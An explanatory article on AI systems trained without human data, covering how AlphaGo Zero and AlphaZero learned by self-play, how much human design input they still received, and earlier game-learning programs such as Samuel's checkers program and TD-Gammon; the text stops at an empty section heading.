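# Human knowledge in AI systems trained without human data

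## What it means to train an AI system without human data

Most AI systems in wide use learned from human data, which are records of things people did, said or judged that developers turn into training examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns by predicting text that people wrote, and its developers then refine it with example answers and ratings from people. Game records and motion capture are also human data.

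A smaller family of AI systems learns without human data. A program may play a board game against itself millions of times, or attempt proofs while a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. This is data-free training, and its best-known product is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the London laboratory DeepMind published in 2017. DeepMind wrote that it learned tabula rasa, Latin for "blank slate", meaning that it began with no knowledge and gained all of it from experience. But people wrote the rules it played by, chose how the board was represented to it, and decided what would count as success. The absence of human data doesn't settle how much human knowledge reaches a system through such choices, or whether that knowledge is about Go or about people.

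AI systems trained without human data usually learn through reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour from its experience of interacting with an environment. A reward function specifies the goal by turning events into a number, and training moves the system towards behaviour that makes that number larger. In Go, the reward function can be as simple as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss.

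### One pass through the AlphaGo Zero loop

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later removed the first stage and started from random play.

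At the centre of the program is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in a position *s* (the stones on the board, with some history) and outputs a list *p*, which gives a probability for every possible move, and a number *v*, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win. Before training, the parameters are random, so both outputs are noise.

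The program also needs a simulator, the code that computes what happens after each action. For Go, this code only has to apply the rules: place the stone, remove captured stones, list the legal moves, and score a finished game. Since the rules leave nothing to chance, the simulator is exact, and the program can use it to try out moves it never plays.

That trying out is tree search: looking ahead by building a branching record of moves and replies. AlphaGo Zero uses a version named Monte Carlo tree search, which directs the lookahead by sampling and averaging. For each move of a training game the program makes 1,600 trips down the tree. A trip ends when it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined; the network evaluates that position once, and the estimate goes back up the path. For every move in the tree the program stores the probability *P* that the network first gave it,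 the number of visits *N*, and the average *Q* of the evaluations beyond it. At each fork the trip follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves at this fork) / (1 + *N*)

where *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has passed through a fork 100 times, so that the square root is 10. A move with *P* = 0.2 and no visits gets a bonus of 2*c*. After nine visits the bonus is down to about 0.2*c*, and from then on the move attracts visits mainly through *Q*. Moves that the network rates highly get an early look, and they keep getting visits if the positions beyond them turn out well.

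The program then uses the visit counts to choose its move. In the first 30 moves of a training game, a move that received half of the visits has about a 50% chance of being chosen. After that, the program plays the most visited move. It stores the search probabilities, *π*, with each position. The program plays both sides this way, which is called self-play, until both sides pass, one side's prospects fall below a resignation threshold, or the game reaches a maximum length. The simulator scores the game, and every stored position gets a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.

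Training uses these stored triples of position, search probabilities and winner. It adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *λ*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third, with a small constant *λ*, penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its games. Periodically, a new version of the network plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best version then generates the next 25,000 games for training.

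The loop improves play because the network plays much better with search than without it. Learning to predict the moves the search chooses makes the network stronger, which makes the next search stronger too. Search still makes a large difference at the end of training. Silver and colleagues measured the final network at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, a rating system for players of competitive games.

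Training uses no human moves. In the first rounds, when the network's outputs are noise, the only reliable information is who won each game, which the simulator determines using scoring rules that people programmed into it.

### The results of 2017

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time controls of the original match, using four of Google's specialised AI chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

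A second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move:

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

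AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In a separate match with two hours per side, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This is close to the roughly 87 wins in 100 that the standard Elo formula predicts from the 327-point gap in their ratings.

AlphaGo Master is AlphaGo Zero's most interesting opponent because it had the same network architecture and learning algorithm. But it started from human games, and it kept hand-designed board features and rollouts (fast playouts to the end of a game that help to judge a position) from the older programs. AlphaGo Zero's 89 to 11 win therefore measures the combined effect of removing all three, and nobody can tell from it how the human games alone affected AlphaGo Master.

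A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training examples, because their source is the main difference between the players. Silver and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict expert moves from KGS, an online Go server. This network was ahead at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves, choosing the right one in 60.4% of the KGS test positions. Yet the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The test compares self-play only with pure imitation, however, and not with a system that begins with human games and then plays itself for just as long.

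After three hours of training, the program focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and influence. It found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later moved on to variants that no professional had known. Its order of discovery differed from the human one, since it learned ladders, long chains of capture that human beginners learn almost at once, only late in training. The program had no access to Go books or their readers, so some of what those books contain can evidently be discovered from the game itself.

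### What the authors claimed

The abstract of the 2017 paper describes a method "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules" and a program that reached superhuman play "starting tabula rasa". *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), written for the general public, describes a system that starts with a neural network that "knows nothing about the game of Go". Silver and Hassabis also stated a larger ambition of creating superhuman algorithms with "no human input", and called the program a significant step towards it.

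These statements differ in strength. The training used no human data, which is a fact about the method. It is fair to say that the network knew nothing of Go at the start, because its parameters were random. The claim about domain knowledge already makes an exception for the rules, and the paper's methods section lists built-in knowledge that goes somewhat further. Silver and Hassabis were careful to describe "no human input" as a goal. The paper's title, which includes "without Human Knowledge", describes that goal better than it describes the method, because the rules of Go are human knowledge.

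### Human data and design input

Distinguishing human data from design input clears up much of the confusion. Design input is everything people decide about a system other than supplying human data. Data-free training by definition uses no human data, but it always uses design input, because a learner needs an environment to learn from and a reward to aim at.

Engineers' design choices can greatly affect the result. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's architecture while keeping the training games the same. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. Each gain was larger than the 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, although the comparison is rough because the measurements come from different set-ups.

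Design input reaches a trained system by several routes, or channels:

- Encodings are the forms in which situations and actions reach the learner, such as a grid of black and white stones.
- Rules fix which actions are legal and how a game ends.
- Formal languages are the notations in which a theorem-proving system receives problems and writes proofs.
- Scripted parts are pieces of behaviour that programmers wrote by hand and that training leaves alone.
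- Rewards state what counts as doing well.
- Simulators compute the consequences of actions. For a robot this takes a model of physics, which is much harder to get exactly right than the rules of Go.
- Task generators produce the levels, worlds or problems that a system trains on, and so settle what there is to learn.
- Selection is what developers do between runs, when they inspect results, change settings, keep some systems and discard others.

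Human data and experience overlap. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then, by Silver and Sutton's account, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Nearly all of its examples were its own, but its training still used human data. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and its experience includes people. They would also let a user's report that a cake was tasty serve as a reward, which counts as experience in their sense but is also a human judgment. "Learning from experience" is therefore a broader term than "training without human data", and a system that learns from experience can still take in a good deal of information about people.

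### Ineffable Intelligence

The claim matters to some AI safety researchers, who hope that systems trained this way would know little about people. It has also attracted a lot of investment, which has gone to Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, launched after leaving DeepMind. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in Europe to that date (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is among the investors and describes the purpose as building systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. The company still had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence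 bet on Google Cloud*).

Silver has explained his reasons in public several times. "We want to go beyond what humans know," he said on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025 (quoted in Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup*, 2026), and he added that this would take systems that figure things out for themselves. At a forum in Heidelberg that September, he gave a more scientific motive. He said that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does not answer "the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). His stated aim for the company is a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*).

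Silver makes the argument more fully in his 2025 paper with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They hold that imitation can reproduce human abilities but probably cannot exceed them in many important fields, and that useful human data is running out. If an expert judges an action before its results are known, they argue, the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for a program that designs materials.

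They also concede that the earlier successes came in simulators, on closed problems with one precisely defined reward, and that the method did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist who shared a panel with Silver in Heidelberg, gave a practical reason. He argued that reinforcement learning works well where trials are fast and almost free, as in Go, whereas every experiment on a physical system takes time and money. Few laboratories could run an experiment 29 million times. Training in a simulator is an obvious remedy, but the system then learns from its programmers' understanding of the physics.

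Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly Ineffable will avoid human data. Silver and Sutton allowed for a small amount, in the form of user feedback that adjusts the reward. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in Ineffable, are more absolute. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they promise a system that uses no pre-training or imitation and learns from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Someone still has to build that world and decide what it should teach.

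## What a blank slate would be, and what AlphaZero was given

*Tabula rasa* can mean at least three things when researchers apply it to an AI system. In the literal sense, the system starts with no built-in structure. In the rules-only sense, it starts with no knowledge of its domain beyond the rules. In the loosest sense, it learns without human examples. AlphaGo Zero meets the loosest sense, because its training used no human games, and no working program could meet the literal one. The disagreement is over whether AlphaGo Zero meets the rules-only sense, and over how much its built-in parts contributed to its results.

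DeepMind's wording moved towards the rules-only reading. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, extends AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as learning tabula rasa, "given no domain knowledge except the game rules". A year later, *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped "tabula rasa" from its abstract and explained the term in the text as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data".

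The same algorithm succeeded at chess, shogi and Go, which is some evidence that AlphaZero started as a blank slate, since an algorithm full of Go knowledge would probably do badly at chess. But this doesn't rule out built-in structure that suits all three games, which have a lot in common. In each, two players take turns on a grid, chance plays no part, and both players can see the whole position.

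### Marcus's formula and the no-free-lunch theorem

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote the best-known criticism of the blank-slate claim. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the question as a formula:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. By "innate" Marcus means acquired independently of learning, which for a program covers everything programmers put in before training. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at a bare minimum, such as an operation that adjusts a network's parameters in response to rewards. The rest would come from experience. He gives no units for the four quantities and no form for *f*, so the formula can serve as a checklist but can't be used to calculate anything.

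Marcus uses "AlphaStar" as a collective name for the board-game programs AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind later gave the same name to an unrelated program for the video game StarCraft II, described in *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019).

Even *a* can't be zero. Marcus cites David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose three Go positions are each either won or lost for Black, which gives eight possible sets of results. Once a learner has seen the first two results, only two sets remain, one in which Black wins the third position and one in which Black loses it. If all eight sets were equally likely at the start, every method of guessing the third result would be right half the time. A learner can do better than chance only if it favors some possibilities over others and that preference happens to match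 the world.

Such a preference is called an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it has seen any evidence. Every learning method has one. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as saying that neural networks assume continuity (roughly, that small changes in the input make small changes in the answer), while methods that reason from stored examples assume that similar cases have similar answers. Marcus also cites a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues to argue that *r* can't be zero either, since a learner has to receive its data in some form and that form affects what it learns.

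These results rule out the literal reading of *tabula rasa*. They show little else, because the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including countless problems with no pattern. Real problems have regularities, and a bias as general as "expect continuity" may be enough to exploit them. The theorem doesn't require the bias to be about Go, or people to supply much of it. Finding out how much people did supply requires looking at the programs.

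### The developers' own lists

DeepMind published an inventory for each program. In the Go paper, Silver and colleagues listed the items that someone would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero to learn a different game of the same general type. There are four:

1. The program has perfect knowledge of the rules, including the legal moves in every position. Games stop after 722 moves at the latest, which is twice the number of points on the board.
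2. Training games use Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the scoring rules that gives a definite result even if play stops early.
3. The input takes the form of a 19-by-19 image, and the network's architecture matches that grid.
4. The program exploits symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing about the game, so every position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and picked one at random each time it evaluated a position during search. It also represented the board from the point of view of the player to move.

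Tree search and the general design of the network aren't on the list, because both would also work for chess. Much of the disagreement with Marcus arises because DeepMind counted what was specific to Go, while Marcus counts everything that training did not produce.

Even by DeepMind's criterion, the list is one item short. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to its search so that it will try unlikely moves, and the noise has a setting of 0.03. DeepMind changed this setting for chess and shogi, so it belongs among the things that a different game requires. The AlphaZero preprint includes it in a list of five:

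1. The input and output have the shape of the board.
2. As in AlphaGo Zero, the program has perfect knowledge of the rules.
3. The rules also shape the encoding, for instance through castling and repetition on the input side and the ways pieces move on the output side.
4. The typical number of legal moves sets the scale of the exploration noise.
5. The typical length of a game sets a cap. Chess and shogi games that go past it count as draws, while Go games stop and receive a score.

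The typical number of legal moves and the typical length of a game aren't rules, since a player could know every rule of chess without knowing either. But they are modest exceptions to the reading that AlphaZero was given only the rules, because a program could measure both by playing games and counting.

### The chess encoding in full

The third item on AlphaZero's list covers a lot of detail. AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of planes, which are 8-by-8 grids with one number for each square. The stack includes 14 planes for each of eight positions, the current one and the seven before it: six for the player's own piece types, six for the opponent's and two for repetition. Seven more planes hold information about the game as a whole.

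| Information | Planes |
|---|---|
| Player's own pieces, 6 types × 8 positions | 48 |
| Opponent's pieces, 6 types × 8 positions | 48 |
| Repetitions, 2 × 8 positions | 16 |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 |
| Total number of moves played | 1 |
| Castling rights, 2 for each player | 4 |
| Moves without progress | 1 |
| Total | 119 |

A player's knight on g1, for example, appears as a 1 at g1 in the plane for that player's knights. The network doesn't have to learn that there are six kinds of piece or two sides, because the encoding already separates the pieces by kind and side.

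The extra planes supply information that the rules depend on but a picture of the board leaves out. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither piece has moved before, and a king that has moved and returned looks the same as one that never moved. AlphaZero therefore receives two planes for each player, showing whether the player still has the right to castle on each side of the board. The repetition planes are included because a chess game is drawn when a position occurs for the third time, and the count of moves without progress is included because fifty such moves also make a draw.

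AlphaZero's input includes planes for castling rights but none for *en passant*. This rule lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, but only on the very next move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page notes that the availability of this capture is implicit in the history, so the network has to work it out by comparing the current position with the previous one.

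The output is a stack of 73 planes of the same size, which gives 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 numbers, one for each move the encoding can express. The position in the grid says which square the moving piece starts from, and the plane says how it moves:

- 56 planes cover straight and diagonal moves, in eight directions and over distances of one to seven squares.
- 8 planes cover the knight's jumps.
- 9 planes cover a pawn that reaches the last rank and becomes a knight, bishop or rook, with three pieces to choose from and three ways of arriving (straight ahead or by a capture to either side). A pawn that arrives by an ordinary move becomes a queen.

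The entry for e2 in the plane for "two squares forward" represents pushing a pawn from e2 to e4. Most of the 4,672 entries are illegal in any given position, because most squares are empty and pieces can't move off the board. A rook on the right-hand edge, for example, can't go further right. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the rules remove more than 99% of the options before the network's probabilities have any effect.

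AlphaZero was given a lot, but nearly all of it restates the rules. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, had much more. Silver and colleagues describe its hand-written measures of piece values, pawn structure and king safety, its opening book, and its tables of solved endgames, all of which contain judgments or results about good play. AlphaZero's planes contain no estimate of what a queen is worth, so the program had to learn from its games that losing one is usually bad.

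### Exploration noise and the length cap

Each part of the encoding follows from the rules of chess, but the exploration noise comes from a judgment about how a search should behave. At the start of each search during training, the program mixes the network's move probabilities with random ones in a ratio of three to one. A move to which the network gave a probability of 1% might draw a random value of 40%. It would then enter the search with a probability of 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 11%, and the search would examine it seriously, which it would not otherwise have done.

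The random values come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw a list of probabilities that add up to one. A large value of its parameter, *α*, gives every move about the same probability, while a small value puts most of the probability on a few moves. DeepMind chose 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, by Weiner, Montañez and colleagues, puts the number of legal moves at about 35, 80 and 250. Multiplying each by its *α* gives 10.5, 12 and 7.5, so the inverse proportion is only approximate.

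Weiner and colleagues call this choice a source of inductive bias and argue that it gives AlphaZero the benefit of human experience. To see how much the choice matters, they trained small versions of AlphaZero on Connect 4, with ten networks for each of ten values of *α* between 0.01 and 100, and played them against each other. The best setting won about 45% of its games, while an *α* of 100, which makes the noise almost uniform, won 32%. In a longer run, networks with *α* at 0.7 won 45% of their games against networks with *α* at 100 and lost 12%.

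The effect looks real, although according to the paper, more tests would be needed to establish statistical significance. It is also much smaller than the difference between learning a game and failing to learn it. In AlphaZero's case, people contributed the insight that noise should shrink as the number of legal moves grows, and the games themselves determine that number.

The cap on game length is similar. Early in training, both sides play almost at random and don't know how to give checkmate, so a game can go on for a very long time. Ending such games saves computing time, but it also records draws in some games that further play would have decided, so what the network learns about those positions comes from the designers' choice rather than the rules of chess.

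### Does the built-in structure explain the success?

Marcus argues that DeepMind built structure into AlphaGo. He concludes that the program's superior performance "stems in part from the additional innate structure that it embodies", and that it therefore illustrates the opposite of blank-slate learning. He supports some steps of this argument much better than others.

Marcus notes that programmers wrote the tree search and laid out the convolutional layers, and that training produced neither. DeepMind's papers confirm this. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every point of the board, so the network can recognise in one corner a pattern it learned in another. Marcus adds that the team knew Go very well and included Fan Hui, a European champion. Their expertise probably influenced the design, but this doesn't show that any particular piece of Go knowledge is in the program.

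AlphaGo Zero's network played far worse without search, which is good evidence that search matters to the strength of the finished program. But the network had learned from searches throughout its training, so this result doesn't show how well a program could learn with no search at all. There is no comparable test for convolution, since all the architectures DeepMind compared were convolutional. Marcus says he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent did as well with a similar amount of training. He may well be right, but DeepMind's comparisons didn't test this prediction.

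Marcus then compares AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. That system received the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. It had no rules, no other game-specific representation, no game-specific way of multiplying its training data and no tree search. Marcus is correct that this comes closer to a blank slate. But by his own account the Atari system also used convolution, so we can't learn anything from the comparison about what convolution contributed.

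The comparison supports Marcus's conclusion only if the Atari system would have failed at Go, and he had no published test of that. He writes that he suspects DeepMind tried it, saw it fail and did not report the failure. This is conjecture, but he treats the failure as a plausible assumption for the rest of the argument. It is much easier to believe that the unaltered Atari system would fall short of the best Go programs. Even a published failure would leave several explanations open, though, because the two systems differ in network size and computing power as well as in what Marcus calls innate structure.

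Marcus calls it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed, and that it would be unlikely to do as well if it removed the rest. The second claim is a prediction rather than an observation. He describes his positive argument, that adding the right knowledge improved the results, as weaker and as starting from speculation. He also concedes that nobody had systematically searched for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

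He also points out that DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and that each copy can play only that game on a board of one size. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation. AlphaZero could do none of this without new programming or training. DeepMind later built a successor, MuZero, that learns its own model of a game. The word "general" in the titles of the AlphaZero papers therefore describes the training algorithm, not the players it produced.

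### What DeepMind took out without loss

In a few cases, DeepMind removed some built-in structure and performance didn't suffer, though it should have if that structure explained the success. For example, every earlier Go program had a rule against filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because doing so is almost always a blunder. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid this mistake.

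AlphaZero's move encoding for chess uses 73 planes, which carry geometric information because they group moves by starting square, direction and distance. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi, and report that the final result was "almost identical although training was slightly slower". They give no figures, and the flat version still received the 119 input planes and used the rules to remove illegal moves. This limited evidence suggests that the geometry of the output saved training time but did not raise the final level of play.

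Convolution may also be less important as built-in knowledge of Go than Marcus implies. Silver and colleagues explain that it suits Go because a local pattern means much the same wherever it occurs and the rules concern neighbouring points. They describe chess and shogi as arguably less suited to it, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Yet the same architecture beat Stockfish at chess in the preprint's match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, so the structure did not have to fit the game closely.

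AlphaZero also dropped the rotations and reflections of the Go board, though it still represented the board from the side of the player to move. It left the symmetries out for Go as well as chess, whereas Marcus treats their absence from the chess experiments as a sign that people chose the right tool for each game. Without them, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The *Science* paper gives the figure as 61%, and Silver and colleagues conclude that a general approach can recover the performance of a program that used symmetry to generate eight times as much data.

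The match can't support quite that much, because other things changed at the same time:

| | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | AlphaZero (Go) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | Yes | No |
| Training games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Trips down the tree per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Source of new games | Best network so far | Latest network |

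AlphaZero played more than four times as many games and used twice as many positions in training. If the games were of similar length, it also did about twice as much searching in total, even though each search was half as long. Its score of 60 wins in 100 games is imprecise, since chance alone could move it by about ten wins in either direction. And its opponent wasn't the stronger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days. The safest reading is that a program can do without the symmetries if it gets more games. In Marcus's terms, AlphaZero had less *r* and *k* but more *e*, and was no weaker.

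### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the 2025 paper about experience, turned this kind of exchange into a general principle in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps in the short run, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually overtake these programs. He called the lesson bitter because the general methods succeed over the human-centred approach that researchers had favoured.

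Sutton named two methods that scale in this way, search and learning. Marcus regards AlphaZero's tree search as innate machinery, which supports building things in, while Sutton regards it as a general method that owes little to what people know about Go. No experiment with AlphaZero can decide between these descriptions, because both men agree about what the program contains.

They disagree about what to build in next. In an October 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, Marcus proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, places and paths, and causality. LeCun replied that none of them needed to be innate. Sutton also opposes this sort of list. He thinks the contents of the world are too complicated to write down, and that developers should build in only methods that let a system discover them.

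AlphaZero gives Sutton some support, since more computing could apparently substitute for the symmetries. But this was possible because an exact simulator supplied as many games as DeepMind could pay for. Marcus gives the contrasting example of a newborn ibex on a cliff. If it had to learn its footing entirely by trial and error, it might not survive its errors, so it does better with some of the skill already in place. A robot that damages itself when it falls faces a similar problem.

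## Hand-made features in early programs said to learn from scratch

Long before AlphaZero, researchers described programs for checkers, backgammon and chess as learning by themselves. Most of these programs were given features as well as the rules and the board. A feature is a quantity that people choose to compute from a position, such as the number of legal moves each side has. According to Silver and colleagues, the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat also computed a long list of features, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

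### What a learner can find when it finds only the weights

Suppose a chess program scores positions with three features, each computed as White's total minus Black's:

score = *w*₁ × material + *w*₂ × mobility + *w*₃ × king safety

Material adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9. Mobility is the number of legal moves, and king safety is the number of pawns sheltering the king. All three weights start at zero. In one position White is a pawn ahead but has six fewer moves and two fewer sheltering pawns, so the features are +1, −6 and −2. White goes on to lose, which counts as −1. A simple learning rule changes each weight by

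step size × (result − score) × feature

With a step size of 0.01, the weights become −0.01, +0.06 and +0.02. The program now scores mobility and king safety as advantages and wrongly scores extra material as a drawback. Thousands more games would correct this, because the side with more material usually wins.

The program learned from experience that mobility is good, but the programmer had to suspect that mobility matters and decide how to count it. The programmer also fixed the value of a queen relative to a pawn inside the material feature, where the learner can't change it. Any two positions with the same three feature values get the same score, whatever the weights, even if one of them contains a pawn that is about to become a queen.

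### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play checkers better than the person who had programmed it. He said it needed the rules, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete and redundant list of parameters that people thought relevant to the game. These parameters were features, and the program had to learn their weights and whether each was good or bad.

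The list had 38 features, of which 16 were in use at any time. The program played both sides of its training games, as two players named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played and replaced features that seemed unimportant with others from the reserve list. Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won.

Samuel defined every feature in an appendix. One feature gives a point for each man on any of eight central squares. Another rewards a player for holding the "Triangle of Oreo", three squares at that player's own end of the board. He wrote that many of the features were vaguely related to those that experts used, and that he had found others more or less by accident. He had also tried to score positions without the usual concepts of checkers, for example by measuring how the pieces were spread around lines across the board, but none of these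 abstract schemes worked. He didn't find a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features either.

The piece count was separate from the 38 other features, and learning could not alter it. The program learned by adjusting its weights to bring its score for a position closer to the score it reached a little later by looking further ahead. A program can satisfy this rule by giving every position the same score, and Samuel noted that his might end up counting the squares on the checkerboard, a number that never changes. The fixed piece count prevented this because captures change it. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose. Samuel therefore regarded the piece count as part of the definition of the task, which makes it closer to a reward function than to a hint about good play. But he also added some hints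 to it by valuing two kings as much as three men and by encouraging trades when the program was ahead.

Recorded games between people also influenced one version of Samuel's checkers program, which memorised positions instead of learning weights. Samuel tested several scoring formulas for it on published games and kept the one that agreed best with the moves of checkers masters. So that version did not meet the definition of data-free training, even though nobody gave it standard openings.

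After 28 games, the version that learned weights was approaching what people described as "a better-than-average player". In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported much stronger play from two changes. He introduced signature tables, which score combinations of features instead of adding up individual features, and improved the procedure for learning from published games. The second change made the program more dependent on human data. The program still could not outplay masters.

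### TD-Gammon with and without expert features

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, came much closer to learning from the board alone. His program TD-Gammon plays backgammon, in which two players race their checkers around a track according to rolls of the dice. A neural network estimates the outcome of each position, and the program picks the move that leads to the best estimate. It learns with TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning, which is Richard Sutton's method of correcting each prediction by the next one:

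change in weights = *α* × (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

Here *Y*ₜ is the estimate at step *t*, *α* is the step size, and ∇*Y*ₖ gives the effect of each weight on an earlier estimate *Y*ₖ. The sum runs over all positions up to step *t*, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If the estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.60 after a move, the rule raises the earlier estimate slightly. This resembles Samuel's rule, except that at the end of the game the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁. TD-Gammon therefore needed no fixed piece count to keep its scores tied to winning.

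In the first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers each player had at each location. Tesauro called these experiments "completely knowledge-free", meaning that he had built in no knowledge of how to play well. The best of these networks had 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games using hand-made features and had won a computer championship in 1989. Tesauro also found patterns in the network's weights that roughly matched what an engineer might call useful features, which Samuel had wanted a program to develop on its own.

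The versions that became famous were different. From version 1.0 onwards, TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's expert features, and these are the versions that faced the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Points lost overall | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

TD-Gammon 1.0 already had the hand-made features, so the later improvement came from other changes. Version 2.0 had much more training and looked further ahead. After training, Tesauro added a formula for decisions about doubling the stakes, which theorists had worked out in the 1970s. TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level from the raw board, but the fact that it later played almost as well as world champions isn't evidence of learning without expert knowledge.

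Derived features also helped programs other than Tesauro's. Matthews (2006) trained networks on backgammon and three related dice games, and found that adding such features to the raw board made stronger players possible. Backgammon may also have been an unusually easy game to start with. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver noted that several attempts to repeat the success in Othello, Go and chess had been disappointing. As reasons, they pointed to backgammon's speed of play, which allows hundreds of thousands of training games, and to the relatively smooth changes in a position's value.

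### Chess programs of the 1990s

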